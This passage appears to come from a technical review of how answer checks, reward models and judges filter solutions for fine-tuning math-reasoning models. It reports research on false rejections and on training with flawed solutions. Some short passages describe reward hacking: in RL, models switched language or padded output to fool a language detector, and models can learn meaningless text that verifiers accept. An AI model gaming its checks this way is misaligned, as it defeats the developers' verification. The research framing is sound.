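Systematic rejections depend on some feature of the solution, such as its notation, so they can remove one method more than another. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the problem is to count the points inside a polygon with *n* sides where two diagonals cross, provided that no three diagonals meet at one point. The reference answer is the number of ways to choose four corners, written with the symbol for combinations. The check rejected the model's answer, *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)/24, although the two are equal. Someone who notices that every four corners give one crossing will naturally write the symbol. Someone who adds up the crossings on each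 diagonal is more likely to arrive at the product. A check that accepts only the symbol would then favour the first approach. The studies above did not count false rejections by method, so the size of this effect is unknown.

#### What happens in reinforcement learning

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, deliberately added both types of error to a check. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model to add and subtract decimals. Training without these errors raised accuracy from about 20% to 90%. One version of the check rejected 20% or 50% of correct answers at random. Another rejected every correct answer that contained the LaTeX marker for a displayed formula, which the models used often.

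Both types of error slowed training, but in most runs the final accuracy was close to that of training without these errors. Gupta and Joshi note one exception, the OLMo model, which finished with lower accuracy when the check rejected half of its correct answers at random. When the errors were systematic, the models first stopped using the marker and then learned the task as usual.

A more extreme check rejected every correct answer written in English. It accepted almost nothing at first, but then the Qwen model switched to Chinese. The OLMo model kept writing in English but added repetitive words that caused the language detector to misidentify the text. Training recovered in both cases because the models could find a form that the check accepted. If a check rejects every answer in an entire subject, there is no such form to find, and the model learns nothing from training on that subject.

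#### What carries over to RFT

Huang and colleagues, Ma and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues measured rejection rates on fixed collections of answers. RFT also filters a fixed collection, so those rates apply to it directly. The recovery in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues doesn't apply to a single round of RFT, because it requires the model to try a new format, get a reward and use that format again in new samples. A single round draws no new samples after filtering, so rejected solutions stay out of the training data.

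More rounds help with the format but don't necessarily bring back a lost method. Suppose the common method outnumbers an unusual one by 29 to 1, as in the earlier example. The common method ends in a fraction 90% of the time and the unusual one 20% of the time, and the check accepts only fractions. After filtering, the odds are about 130 to 1. In the next round, the model may write nearly all its answers as fractions, so the check no longer rejects one method more often than the other. But the odds start at 130 to 1, and nothing in the procedure moves them back. Reinforcement learning may have the same problem. Egashira and colleagues don't rule this out, because they tracked accuracy on a simple arithmetic task and not the variety of methods.

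In one respect, false rejections do less harm in RFT than in GRPO, because RFT only leaves the rejected solution out of the training data, while GRPO trains the model away from it.

### Reducing false rejections

#### Better parsing

The easiest improvement is to clean up answers before comparing them. In Xin's audit, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures of Math-Verify's default setting. Fixing only those would raise its acceptance of the rewrites from 79.9% to about 98.6%. The program should also remove the box around the answer first. When Xin left the box in place, acceptance ranged from 0% to 75.1%, depending on the check.

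In tests by Huang and colleagues, replacing string matching with a check that parses LaTeX cut the share of correct mathematics answers rejected from 14% to 7%, with almost no increase in wrong answers accepted.

Keeping a solution if either of two checks accepts it can help even more, provided the checks fail on different answers. Xin found that DeepSeekMath's normaliser and Math-Verify's default setting disagreed on 31.4% of the rewrites. Given how many each accepts, about 99% of the rewrites must pass at least one of them. Neither accepted any of the off-by-one answers in the audit. Both checks will still reject some correct real answers, especially answers in words, but running the second check takes almost no extra compute.

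Some developers avoid the problem by training only on questions with simple numerical answers. Xu and colleagues trained some models on 5,000 such questions and others on 5,000 Big-Math questions that had produced false rejections, using the same rule-based check for both. The models trained on the simple questions scored 6 to 7 points lower on a set of problems with hard-to-check answers. The two training sets differ in other ways, so the form of the answers may not explain the whole gap, but the result is a reason not to discard hard-to-check questions too quickly.

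#### A second look at rejected answers

Rule-based checks are rarely wrong when they accept an answer, so a slower check only has to look at the rejections. Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, to do this. It takes the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and outputs "True" or "False". Used alongside Prime Verifier in reinforcement learning, TinyV raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 51.8% to 54.5%, and that of a version specialised in mathematics from 57.2% to 60.0%. Training took 6% longer. A variant that wrote out its reasoning before each verdict performed about as well but nearly tripled the training time.

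Much of this gain comes from one benchmark, which Xu and colleagues built from problems whose answers are hard to check. Without it, the average gain is 0.2 points for the general model and 1.6 points for the mathematics model. The other three benchmarks were scored with Prime Verifier, which may have missed some improvement. The training problems also came from those with known false rejections, so TinyV had more to correct than it would in an ordinary dataset. Xu and colleagues expect the benefit to extend to methods based on rejection sampling but did not test this.

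Huang and colleagues found a similar gain with an existing 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model not trained to check answers. When they used it as a second check after Math-Verify, average accuracy at the end of reinforcement learning rose from 55.0% to 57.3%, but training took 25.7% longer.

Rechecking rejected answers also lets through some wrong ones. The next table shows how the untrained model from that experiment and the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier from Ma and colleagues performed on answers that Math-Verify had rejected.

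| Dataset and second check | Correct answers recovered | Wrong answers among those it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, untrained model | 50% | 30% |
| DeepScaleR, trained verifier | 80% | 10% |
| Skywork-OR1, untrained model | 33% | 48% |
| Skywork-OR1, trained verifier | 84% | 14% |

On Skywork-OR1, almost half of the answers that the untrained model accepted were wrong. These wrong answers are a small addition to a large set of accepted answers, but like other false acceptances, they are concentrated on hard problems. Suppose a rule-based check rejects 10% of correct answers, and a second check recovers them all but also accepts 1% of wrong answers. For every 1,000 samples on a problem that the generating model solves 90% of the time, the second check adds 90 correct solutions and 1 wrong one. If the generating model solves the problem only 1% of the time, the second check adds 1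 correct solution and about 10 wrong ones.

A developer can therefore use a single small model to check answers to problems that the generator usually solves, but hard problems need a stricter check. Xu and colleagues required two different language models to agree when they labelled their data, and this worked well in their manual review. The extra computation is easier to justify in RFT than in reinforcement learning, because a single-round dataset needs checking only once.

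#### Trained verifiers

Ma and colleagues replaced the rule-based check with a trained verifier that writes a short chain of reasoning about whether two answers are equivalent before it gives a verdict. The verifier accepted 78.7% of the 50,000 answers that Gemini had marked correct, while the rule-based check accepted 22.2%. This test favours the verifier because its training data also came from Gemini's verdicts, but it also did well in tests by Huang and colleagues, who used GPT-4o to judge answers.

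The effect on training was much smaller than the difference in recall. After 120 steps of reinforcement learning with the verifier, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 60.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject test, compared with 58.1% when trained with the rule-based check. On three other measures, the gains ranged from 0.4 to 1.5 points. Gupta and Joshi cite another verifier that was far more accurate than Math-Verify on fixed answers but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. The correct answers that pass a rule-based check may already be enough for the model to learn most of what it can from these problems. Average accuracy is also a poor measure of rare methods, so a small gain doesn't rule out a useful change in variety.

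Trained verifiers add a new risk, that a model in reinforcement learning can learn to produce meaningless text that they accept. A single round of RFT gives the model no chance to learn this, though repeated rounds might. Running the rule-based check first saves compute but doesn't remove the risk, because the verifier still judges everything the rules reject.

Solutions recovered by any of these methods need their final answers reformatted before training. They failed the rule-based check because of how they present their answers. Fine-tuning on them unchanged would teach the model to write more answers in that form, so the check would reject more of its solutions in the next round. Since the developer has the reference answer, a program can add it in a box at the end of each recovered solution and leave the reasoning as it is.

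## Filtering by reward models and by checks on the steps

An answer check accepts any solution with the right final answer, even if the reasoning is wrong. It also doesn't work on proofs or open-ended questions, which have no short reference answer. Developers can address both problems with a reward model or with a judge, a language model that reads a solution and gives a verdict. Reward models and judges also make errors, and these affect which problems and methods reach the training data.

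### Keeping the best sample or everything above a threshold

A developer can either keep every sample that scores above a fixed threshold or use best-of-N selection, which keeps only the top-scoring of the N samples for each problem.

In the earlier example of a common method (58% of samples) and an unusual one (2%), a reward model that always ranked the common method higher almost never kept an unusual solution from a batch of 16. Real scores vary more. The next table assumes that each method's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, that the unusual method's average is one point lower, and that wrong solutions always score lowest. It compares best-of-N selection with a threshold that half of the common solutions pass. Without selection by score, common solutions outnumber unusual ones 29 to 1.

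| Samples per problem | Odds, threshold | Odds, best-of-N | Unusual solutions kept per 1,000 problems, threshold | Unusual solutions kept per 1,000 problems, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 91 to 1 | 59 to 1 | 13 | 16 |
| 16 | 91 to 1 | 178 to 1 | 51 | 6 |
| 64 | 91 to 1 | 360 to 1 | 203 | 3 |

When a filter keeps every solution that scores above a threshold, a solution's chance of being kept doesn't depend on how many are sampled, so drawing more samples adds more unusual solutions. Drawing more samples leaves fewer unusual solutions under best-of-N selection, which keeps only the highest-scoring of the N samples.

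If a reward model scores correct solutions to hard problems lower than correct solutions to easy ones, a single threshold removes more of the hard problems. Best-of-N selection avoids this because it compares only solutions to the same problem. A strict threshold can also reject many correct solutions. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong solutions but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

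A reasonable compromise is to run the answer check first and then keep the top-scoring half of the accepted solutions to each problem. In the example, this gives odds of roughly 90 to 1 at larger sample counts and keeps every solved problem in the data.

### Whether reward models favour common methods

There is a theoretical reason to expect reward models to favor common reasoning. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes reasoning as a path through a tree whose branches are either likely or unlikely. For example, to decide whether 3.9 is greater than 3.11, a model can compare the digits from left to right or do a calculation. Comparing digits is the common method and works on most such questions, but only the calculation works on 0.8 + 3.1 > 2.11 + 1.0. A reward model that has learned how often each method succeeds will score the common one higher,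 even when both are correct.

This argument's conclusion follows largely from its assumption that common routes are right more often. Bu and colleagues also caution that their simplified model may not apply directly to large language models.

A softer form of best-of-N selection picks a sample at random, with a probability that rises with its score. In the example above, if the probability is proportional to *e* raised to the score, the odds approach 79 to 1 as the number of samples grows, whereas under ordinary best-of-N selection they would keep rising.

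The experimental evidence mostly concerns style. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers trained a model to earn high scores from a process reward model, and rephrasing its solutions removed 43% of the gain in score. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) traces part of this problem to the training data. Even a failed solution often contains many correct steps before its first serious error, so most of the step labels are positive. Reward models trained on such labels tend to give too much credit to steps that are fluent and plausible on their own. Gupta and Joshi also report that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a well-known collection of labelled steps, are wrong.

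A preference for familiar wording could put unusual methods at a disadvantage, but none of these results directly compares the scores of common and unusual methods. A developer who has grouped solutions by method can make that comparison by averaging each method's scores on each problem.

### Judges that do not know the answer

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested how well language models judge solutions without a reference answer. Fifteen models wrote solutions to 2,347 mathematics problems and to questions on general knowledge and logic, and each model judged solutions from all fifteen. Zhou and colleagues sorted the problems into four equal groups by difficulty. According to Gupta and Joshi, the false rejection rate was 49.0% for the hardest group and 0.6% for the easiest.

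The judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, but their own answers to hard problems were often wrong. Zhou and colleagues found such mistakes in 39.1% of false rejections on hard problems. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and then Bob moves a random ball to hers. The probability that the bags end up with the same colours is 1/3, because two of the six balls in Bob's bag have the colour that Alice moved. As the judge, GPT-4o also counted two working choices out of six, but it then gave 1/5 as the correct probability and rejected the solution.

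These false rejections add to the shortage of hard problems. Suppose a model solves an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time. A perfect filter would accept nine solutions to the easy problem for every solution to the hard one. With the rejection rates above, the ratio rises to almost 18 to 1.

Drawing more samples may not fix this. If a judge keeps getting the same wrong answer to a problem, it will reject every correct solution, whatever method the solution uses. This kind of error probably removes whole problems from the training data more than it removes particular methods. The results fit that explanation, since acceptance rates varied more among hard problems than among easier ones.

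A larger judge doesn't necessarily help either. On hard mathematics problems, judges levelled off at a score of about 65%, the average of their accuracy on correct solutions and their accuracy on wrong ones, where guessing would give 50%. Judges also missed more errors in solutions by stronger models, because these models make fewer obvious slips and contradict themselves less. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Over repeated rounds of self-training, an unchanged judge may therefore let through more wrong solutions as the model improves.

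If a reference answer exists, the developer should include it in the judge's prompt, so that the judge doesn't rely on its own answer.

### Right answers with flawed steps

A solution can reach the right answer through reasoning that doesn't support it. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied such solutions in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. The solutions came from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had trained by reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct final answers. Four people helped sort the flaws in the reasoning into six types.

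| Type of flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked condition | Dividing by *x* without checking that it isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Testing *n* = 1, 2 and 3, then declaring a rule true for all *n* | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing *x* = 1003 after confused steps that don't lead to it | 21 |
| Unproven assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the right case | 18 |
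| Irrelevant error | Getting −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Some of these flaws are likely to do more harm in training than others. An unchecked condition is often a gap in an otherwise sound argument, and adding one sentence can fix it. In a miracle step or a numerical coincidence, the written reasoning does not justify the answer. Those two types account for 43 of the 131 flaws.

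Miracle steps may come from memorized answers. When Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws. If the model had seen some of the problems and their answers before, training problems that are widely available online are more likely to produce this kind of solution. But the link is only a correlation, and easier problems or guessable answers could explain part of it.

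#### How common flawed solutions are

Solutions with correct answers but flawed reasoning seem to be rare on problems of moderate difficulty. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that correct answers and correct reasoning almost always went together on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems. The test used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare each solution with a reference solution.

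Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check solutions step by step and found that those with correct answers were more likely to contain flawed reasoning on harder problems. General-purpose models produced more of these false positives than models specialised in mathematics. On the competition set AIME, even a specialised model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower rate than a general Llama model with 70 billion.

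Flawed solutions can also make a dataset's coverage look better than it is. Mang and colleagues gave their model 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem and measured the share of problems with at least one correct answer. That share fell by 31.2 percentage points when they counted only correct answers whose reasoning Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged sound. An answer check would count the problems in that gap as solved, although Gemini judged every accepted solution to them flawed.

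Wang and colleagues used scores from a 72-billion-parameter reward model to choose among up to 256 samples for each AIME problem, but the chosen solutions included flawed ones at every sample count.

#### Reasoning that a program can check

Judging natural-language reasoning always leaves room for disagreement. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, avoided this by using artificial word problems for which a program has a record of every quantity and how it depends on the others. They trained a small 124-million-parameter model from scratch, only on valid solutions to problems that needed up to 15 operations, and then tested it on longer problems, with 4,096 at each length.

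| Operations needed | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Invalid reasoning, among correct answers | 0.5% | 7.5% | 31.6% |
| Form and arithmetic correct, among invalid reasoning | 95% | 78% | 51% |

The last row shows that in half or more of the invalid solutions, the form and the arithmetic were correct. The mistake in these solutions was nearly always a step that used the wrong quantity. A calculator check that only recomputes the arithmetic would accept all of them.

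The 31.6% probably overstates how often such reasoning would mislead a model in training. Nearly half of the invalid solutions at that length were ones the program couldn't parse. Those it could read and found faulty make up about 17% of correct answers. The program also rejects a step that uses the wrong quantity, even if it has the same value as the right one. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 22, so flawed reasoning is much more likely to reach the right answer by chance than in ordinary mathematics. The rise from 0.5% still fits the human checks by Wang and colleagues, who also found more flawed solutions on harder problems.

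### How flawed reasoning affects the trained model

The argument for checking steps is that fine-tuning raises the probability of every part of an accepted solution, including a bad step. If the model learns to jump to a memorized answer, for example, that habit won't help on a new problem.

Puduppully and colleagues provide some evidence on this by damaging the reasoning in the training solutions while leaving the final answers correct. In some runs, they shuffled the tokens of the opening sentences. In another, they replaced the reasoning with reasoning from an unrelated problem.

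| Training solutions | Accuracy at 15 operations | At 20 | At 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid reasoning | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Opening 21% of tokens scrambled | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| Opening 29% of tokens scrambled | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Reasoning from another problem | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| Answer only | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Reasoning from unrelated problems was no better than no reasoning at all. That model still solved 82% of test problems with up to 15 operations, many of which were short, so a developer who tests a model only on easy problems could overlook the harm from flawed training solutions.

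Scrambling a fifth of each solution, however, made almost no difference. Training solutions can therefore contain a lot of nonsense and still be useful if enough of the working is intact. This suggests that miracle steps, which replace the working, do more harm than small slips within a sound argument. The effects may be smaller with RFT data than with these datasets, because only some RFT solutions are flawed and the models trained on them can already reason.

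### Wrong steps that do not affect the answer

The argument against strict step checks is that many wrong steps have no effect on the answer. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, mapped which steps depend on which in 1,260 solutions and arguments from five models, mostly with the help of Gemini. For the three reasoning models, which write long solutions and often revise them, they traced what became of each wrong step in mathematics and science problems:

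- 79.6% had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning.
- 6.0% fed into a final answer that was nevertheless correct.
- 14.4% fed into a wrong final answer.

These figures are the share of steps that were wrong, including steps in solutions that reached a wrong answer, so they do not show how many correct solutions a strict check would discard. That number could be large because the solutions are so long. QwQ-32B, one of the models, averaged 456 steps per AIME problem. If each step had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, only about 1% of 456-step solutions would be free of errors, compared with 74% of 30-step solutions. A check that rejects any solution containing an error therefore favours short solutions and methods that need few steps.

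Reasoning models also correct their own mistakes. Lee and colleagues counted 19.1 checks of intermediate steps per solution and 6.1 checks of a finished answer. When a model explicitly replaced an earlier step, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. A strict check on the steps would reject these solutions for mistakes the model had already fixed.

A proof by contradiction starts from an assumption that the writer expects to be false and shows that it leads to an impossible result. Lee and colleagues found 161 instances of this pattern. A judge that checks each step separately may mark the assumption as an error. A strict filter would then remove a valid method from the training data, even when the model had used it correctly.

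### A corrected slip and two slips that cancel

The ticket problem from the beginning (two adults at 24 euros and three children at 12, for a total of 84) shows why the role of an error matters more than its presence. Here are two more solutions:

- **Solution E:** Two adults pay 2 × 24 = 46. Wait, that should be 48. Three children pay 3 × 12 = 36. Together that is 48 + 36 = 84.
- **Solution F:** Two adults pay 2 × 24 = 46. Three children pay 3 × 12 = 38. Together that is 46 + 38 = 84.

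| Filter | Solution E | Solution F |
|---|---|---|
| Check the final answer | Kept | Kept |
| Reject any wrong step | Discarded | Discarded |
| Reject if the answer depends on a wrong step | Kept | Discarded |

Only the last filter gives a sensible result for both E and F. In E, the total uses the corrected figure of 48, so the slip doesn't affect it. In F, the total uses two wrong figures whose errors happen to cancel, and the same reasoning with only one of those errors would give a wrong total.

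The scores of a process reward model can hide this difference, depending on how the developer combines them. Suppose the model gives each wrong step 0.1 and every other step 0.95. If the developer uses the lowest step score, E and F both get 0.1. If the developer uses the average, E gets 0.74 and F gets 0.38, so a threshold of 0.6 would separate them. But averaging can hide a fatal error in a long solution. If one of twenty steps is wrong, the average is still 0.91.

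Fine-tuning on the full text of Solution E would also make the model slightly more likely to write 46. To avoid this, the developer can leave the wrong calculation in the text but exclude its tokens from the training objective. The model then learns to write the correction without learning to make the mistake.

### Results of rewarding sound reasoning

Mang and colleagues tested whether rewarding sound reasoning reduces the flaws they had found. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a rubric, or list of grading criteria, for each training problem. They designed the rubrics to accept any valid method, even if the reference solution didn't use it. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to score solutions from 0 to 10 against these rubrics.

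This model was better at finding flawed solutions than the alternatives tested. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flawed solutions a check catches with the share of flagged solutions that are actually flawed, was 0.69. An existing process reward model scored 0.38, and a language model given a list of the flaw types scored 0.55. Even so, 17.6% of the solutions with a perfect rubric score were flawed, so a developer who kept only perfect-scoring solutions would still train on some bad reasoning.

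Reinforcement learning with the rubric score as the reward produced at least one soundly reasoned solution in 1,024 attempts for 62.6% of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 26.7% when the reward depended only on the final answer. The number of miracle steps in the test solutions fell from 175 to 50, and unchecked conditions fell from 232 to 113.

Irrelevant errors, however, rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute this to longer, more detailed solutions, which leave more room for small mistakes. A filter that rejects any wrong step would penalise these solutions, although the reasoning had improved overall. Mang and colleagues also note that the scorer stays fixed during training and may score new kinds of valid reasoning too low.

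Rewarding step scores can also sharply reduce accuracy. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters using a process reward model's scores as the main reward. The model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. Using the process reward model only when every attempt at a problem had failed avoided this drop.

All of these results come from reinforcement learning. As with trained verifiers, a single round of RFT gives the model no chance to learn such tricks. Best-of-N selection still carries a milder form of the risk, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a solution that scores well for the wrong reasons. If even a few accepted solutions exploit a weakness in the check, the model trained on them can learn to do the same.

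### Deciding how strict to be

*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) proposes that, in solutions with the right answer, correct steps earn a bonus and wrong steps a penalty, both proportional to the model's success rate on that problem. This is meant to let the model find solutions to hard problems before training refines its reasoning.

Applied to RFT, this would mean a strict check on easy problems and a lenient one on hard problems. A strict check does little harm on easy problems, where a developer may have a dozen accepted solutions and would still have enough after discarding half. But a lenient check is risky on hard problems, because lucky guesses make up a larger share of their accepted solutions.

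For hard problems, checking whether the answer depends on a mistake is better than dropping the step check or rejecting every solution that contains an error. The developer can give the judge the reference answer, and a reference solution if one exists, and instruct it to accept other valid methods and ignore errors that the solution later corrects. If the only accepted solution has a small gap, such as an unchecked condition, a language model can repair that step and the developer can run both checks again. A miracle step is harder to repair because the reasoning itself is missing, so the developer should discard the solution unless a new attempt fills the gap.

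Reward scores are safest for choosing between solutions that use the same method. A developer can group the accepted solutions by method and keep the highest-scoring one or two in each group. This helps to remove clumsy or careless solutions without eliminating any method.

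## Learning from the rejected solutions

An answer check discards a solution for one wrong number at the end, whatever comes before it, so the solutions that RFT throws away vary a great deal in quality. The ticket problem, with its correct total of 84 euros, can go wrong in several ways:

| Type of failure | Example | Usable part |
|---|---|---|
| Late slip | Two adults pay 48 and three children pay 36. Together that is 48 + 36 = 74. | Everything except the last sum |
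| Sound opening that goes astray | Two adults pay 48. Children pay half price, so the three children together pay half of 48, which is 24. The total is 72. | The first step |
| Repeated misconception | There are five people, and 5 × 24 = 120. | Very little, unless a correction follows |

A developer can often tell slips from misconceptions without reading the solutions. Slips produce different wrong answers, so eight failed samples might give 74, 94, 86 and several other totals, while a misconception produces the same wrong answer repeatedly. If nearly all samples agree on one rejected answer, the reference answer may be wrong.

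In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) measured how a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model failed on DeepMath, a collection of mathematics problems. The model almost always solved about 40% of the problems and almost never solved about 18%. It solved the other 42% or so in some samples but not others. If it failed half the time on that last group, slightly more than half of all its wrong solutions came from there. Those wrong solutions are the easiest to use because the developer also has a correct solution to the same problem. Harder problems generally produced a wider range of wrong answers, but on some of them the model gave nearly the same wrong answer every time.

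Many rejected solutions contain only small mistakes. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, read ten wrong solutions from each of two models and found only minor problems in six from the first model and seven from the second. They also read ten solutions with right answers from each model and judged four from the first and two from the second to be fundamentally flawed.

### Training directly on wrong solutions

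Chandra and colleagues then tested whether wrong solutions could replace correct ones. They used Gemma 2 27B, a Google model, to generate 64 solutions to each training problem and, where possible, randomly picked one correct and one wrong solution per problem. They fine-tuned smaller models on each set and compared the results with fine-tuning on human-written solutions. The tests included MBPP, a set of programming problems, and Countdown, a puzzle where the model combines given numbers to reach a target.

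| Test | Model trained | Human-written | Wrong, model-written | Correct, model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemma 2 2B | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 59% | 58% |
| MATH | Gemma 2 2B | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| MATH | Gemma 2 9B | 30% | 32% | 34% |
| MBPP | Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 43% | 49% |
| Countdown | Llama 3.1 8B | None available | 21% | 38% |

Fine-tuning on wrong solutions worked better than fine-tuning on human-written ones in every comparison, but the human-written solutions were a weak baseline. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma model already scored 17% on MATH without fine-tuning when its prompt included four worked examples.

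Training on wrong solutions beat training on correct ones only on GSM8K, where the two sets covered different problems. Gemma 27B wrote wrong solutions to only 594 GSM8K problems, which were presumably among the harder ones, while the correct set was a random 594 out of 6,913. On Countdown, where every calculation has to be exact, training on correct solutions gave about twice the accuracy of training on wrong ones.

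In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller gap. They had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, which gave 22,222 solutions with the right answer and 25,778 with a wrong one. They fine-tuned several models on each set. On five mathematics benchmarks, the models trained on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones and 94.7% of their improvement over the starting models. On tests of science, general knowledge and programming, the two groups' average scores usually differed by about a point.

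The wrong set contains more attempts at hard problems than the correct set, but another experiment suggests that this difference had little effect. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on many solutions to 444 problems that it already solved in at least seven of eight attempts, and it improved about as much as when they used 3,000 random problems. This seems to conflict with the gains that DART-Math got from sampling hard problems more. The results may differ because Yu and colleagues started from base models, which still had a lot to learn about writing out a solution.

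Adding wrong solutions to the training data helped less as the number of correct ones grew. Trained on only 512 correct solutions, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 20.4% on the mathematics benchmarks. Adding five wrong solutions for each correct one raised this to 26.4%, though some of the gain may come from having six times as many examples. Gurung and colleagues report a more extreme result: a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learned more from its own failed but strategically varied solutions than from ordinary samples by a 235-billion-parameter teacher.

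#### Results in other subjects

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, trained five models on either correct or wrong mathematics solutions generated by Qwen3-8B. On mathematics benchmarks, models trained on wrong solutions scored between 4.5 points lower and 2.1 points higher than those trained on correct ones. On tests of general reasoning, they scored 10 to 15 points higher. Training on both kinds of solution kept nearly all of this advantage in general reasoning.

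Part of the difference arises because training on the correct solutions lowered performance. Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, before this training, 42.0% after training on correct mathematics solutions, and 62.1% after training on wrong ones. When models were trained on MMLU questions and tested on mathematics, wrong solutions helped three of the models by 3 to 4 points and made no clear difference to the two largest.

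In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) isolated the effect of the reasoning by keeping every final answer correct. The reasoning in their training examples first identifies the type of question, then the fact that answers it. For the incorrect version, they substituted a wrong type and a wrong fact. The question sets cover overlapping events (CoTemp QA), web searches (MARCO) and short stories (bAbI).

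| Question set | Model trained | Answer only | Correct reasoning | Incorrect reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3 1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp QA | Llama 3.2 1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp QA | Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO | Qwen3 1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO | Llama 3.2 1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI | Qwen3 1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
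| bAbI | Llama 3.2 1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Training on incorrect reasoning worked better than training on correct reasoning in three comparisons and worse in four. In five of the seven, training on answers alone beat training on correct reasoning, so the reasoning contributed little. The results are therefore weak evidence about mathematics, where each step usually depends on the one before.

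### When faulty solutions do harm

Faulty solutions do much more damage when they are wrong throughout. Chandra and colleagues prompted Gemma 27B to write thoroughly flawed solutions to the MATH training problems, with invented formulas and false lemmas. They then trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on a mix of these and correct solutions.

| Share of thoroughly flawed solutions | Accuracy on MATH |
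|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

The model scored 12% without fine-tuning or worked examples in its prompt, so training only on thoroughly flawed solutions made it worse. Ordinary wrong solutions, which had led to a score of 19%, were about as useful as the mixture in which a quarter of the solutions were thoroughly flawed.

In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) damaged training data more systematically. They sorted a model's real mistakes into six types, such as multiplying instead of dividing. A program then inserted one type of mistake into either the first or last calculation of human-written GSM8K solutions and carried the wrong value to the final answer. Other versions damaged only the reasoning or only the final answer. They varied the share of damaged solutions from 10% to 100%, producing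 361 training sets, including the undamaged one.

OLMo 2, a model with 1 billion parameters, was trained on each set and given two attempts at each test problem. It solved 43.6% of the problems in at least one attempt after training on undamaged data, and an average of 13.8% when every training solution was damaged.

Several differences may explain why this loss was so much larger than the one Yu and colleagues found. In a third of the damaged sets, correct reasoning led to a final answer that contradicted it, which trains the model to answer wrongly even when its reasoning is correct. Each set also repeated a single type of mistake, so the model could learn that mistake as a rule. A model's own wrong solutions contain many different mistakes, none repeated often enough for the model to learn it as a rule.

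#### Recovery through reinforcement learning

Misra and colleagues then trained every model further with GRPO, using correct reference answers. Average accuracy rose to about 60% regardless of how much of the data they had damaged, and accuracy with the worst set was only 1.8 points lower than with the undamaged one. GRPO without prior fine-tuning reached 35.0%.

Very little fine-tuning was enough to close that gap. Fine-tuning on eight three-line examples of wrong addition, one of which gave 26 as the sum of 655 and 115, led to a score of 69.3% after GRPO, compared with 60.7% for full human-written solutions. The examples could not have taught the model arithmetic, so they probably helped by teaching it how to lay out an answer.

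A developer who plans to follow RFT with reinforcement learning may therefore be able to tolerate more errors in the training data than the accuracy after fine-tuning suggests. But this evidence comes from one small model and one set of grade-school problems. It also covers only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether GRPO brings back methods that the damaged data made rarer.

### Why wrong solutions can be useful

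A wrong solution can still help, and an obvious reason is that some of its steps are sound. Chandra and colleagues saw a steady decline as they added flawed solutions, which supports this explanation. Researchers have also proposed explanations based on style, working habits and mislabelling, and these lead to different predictions.

#### Closeness to the model's own writing

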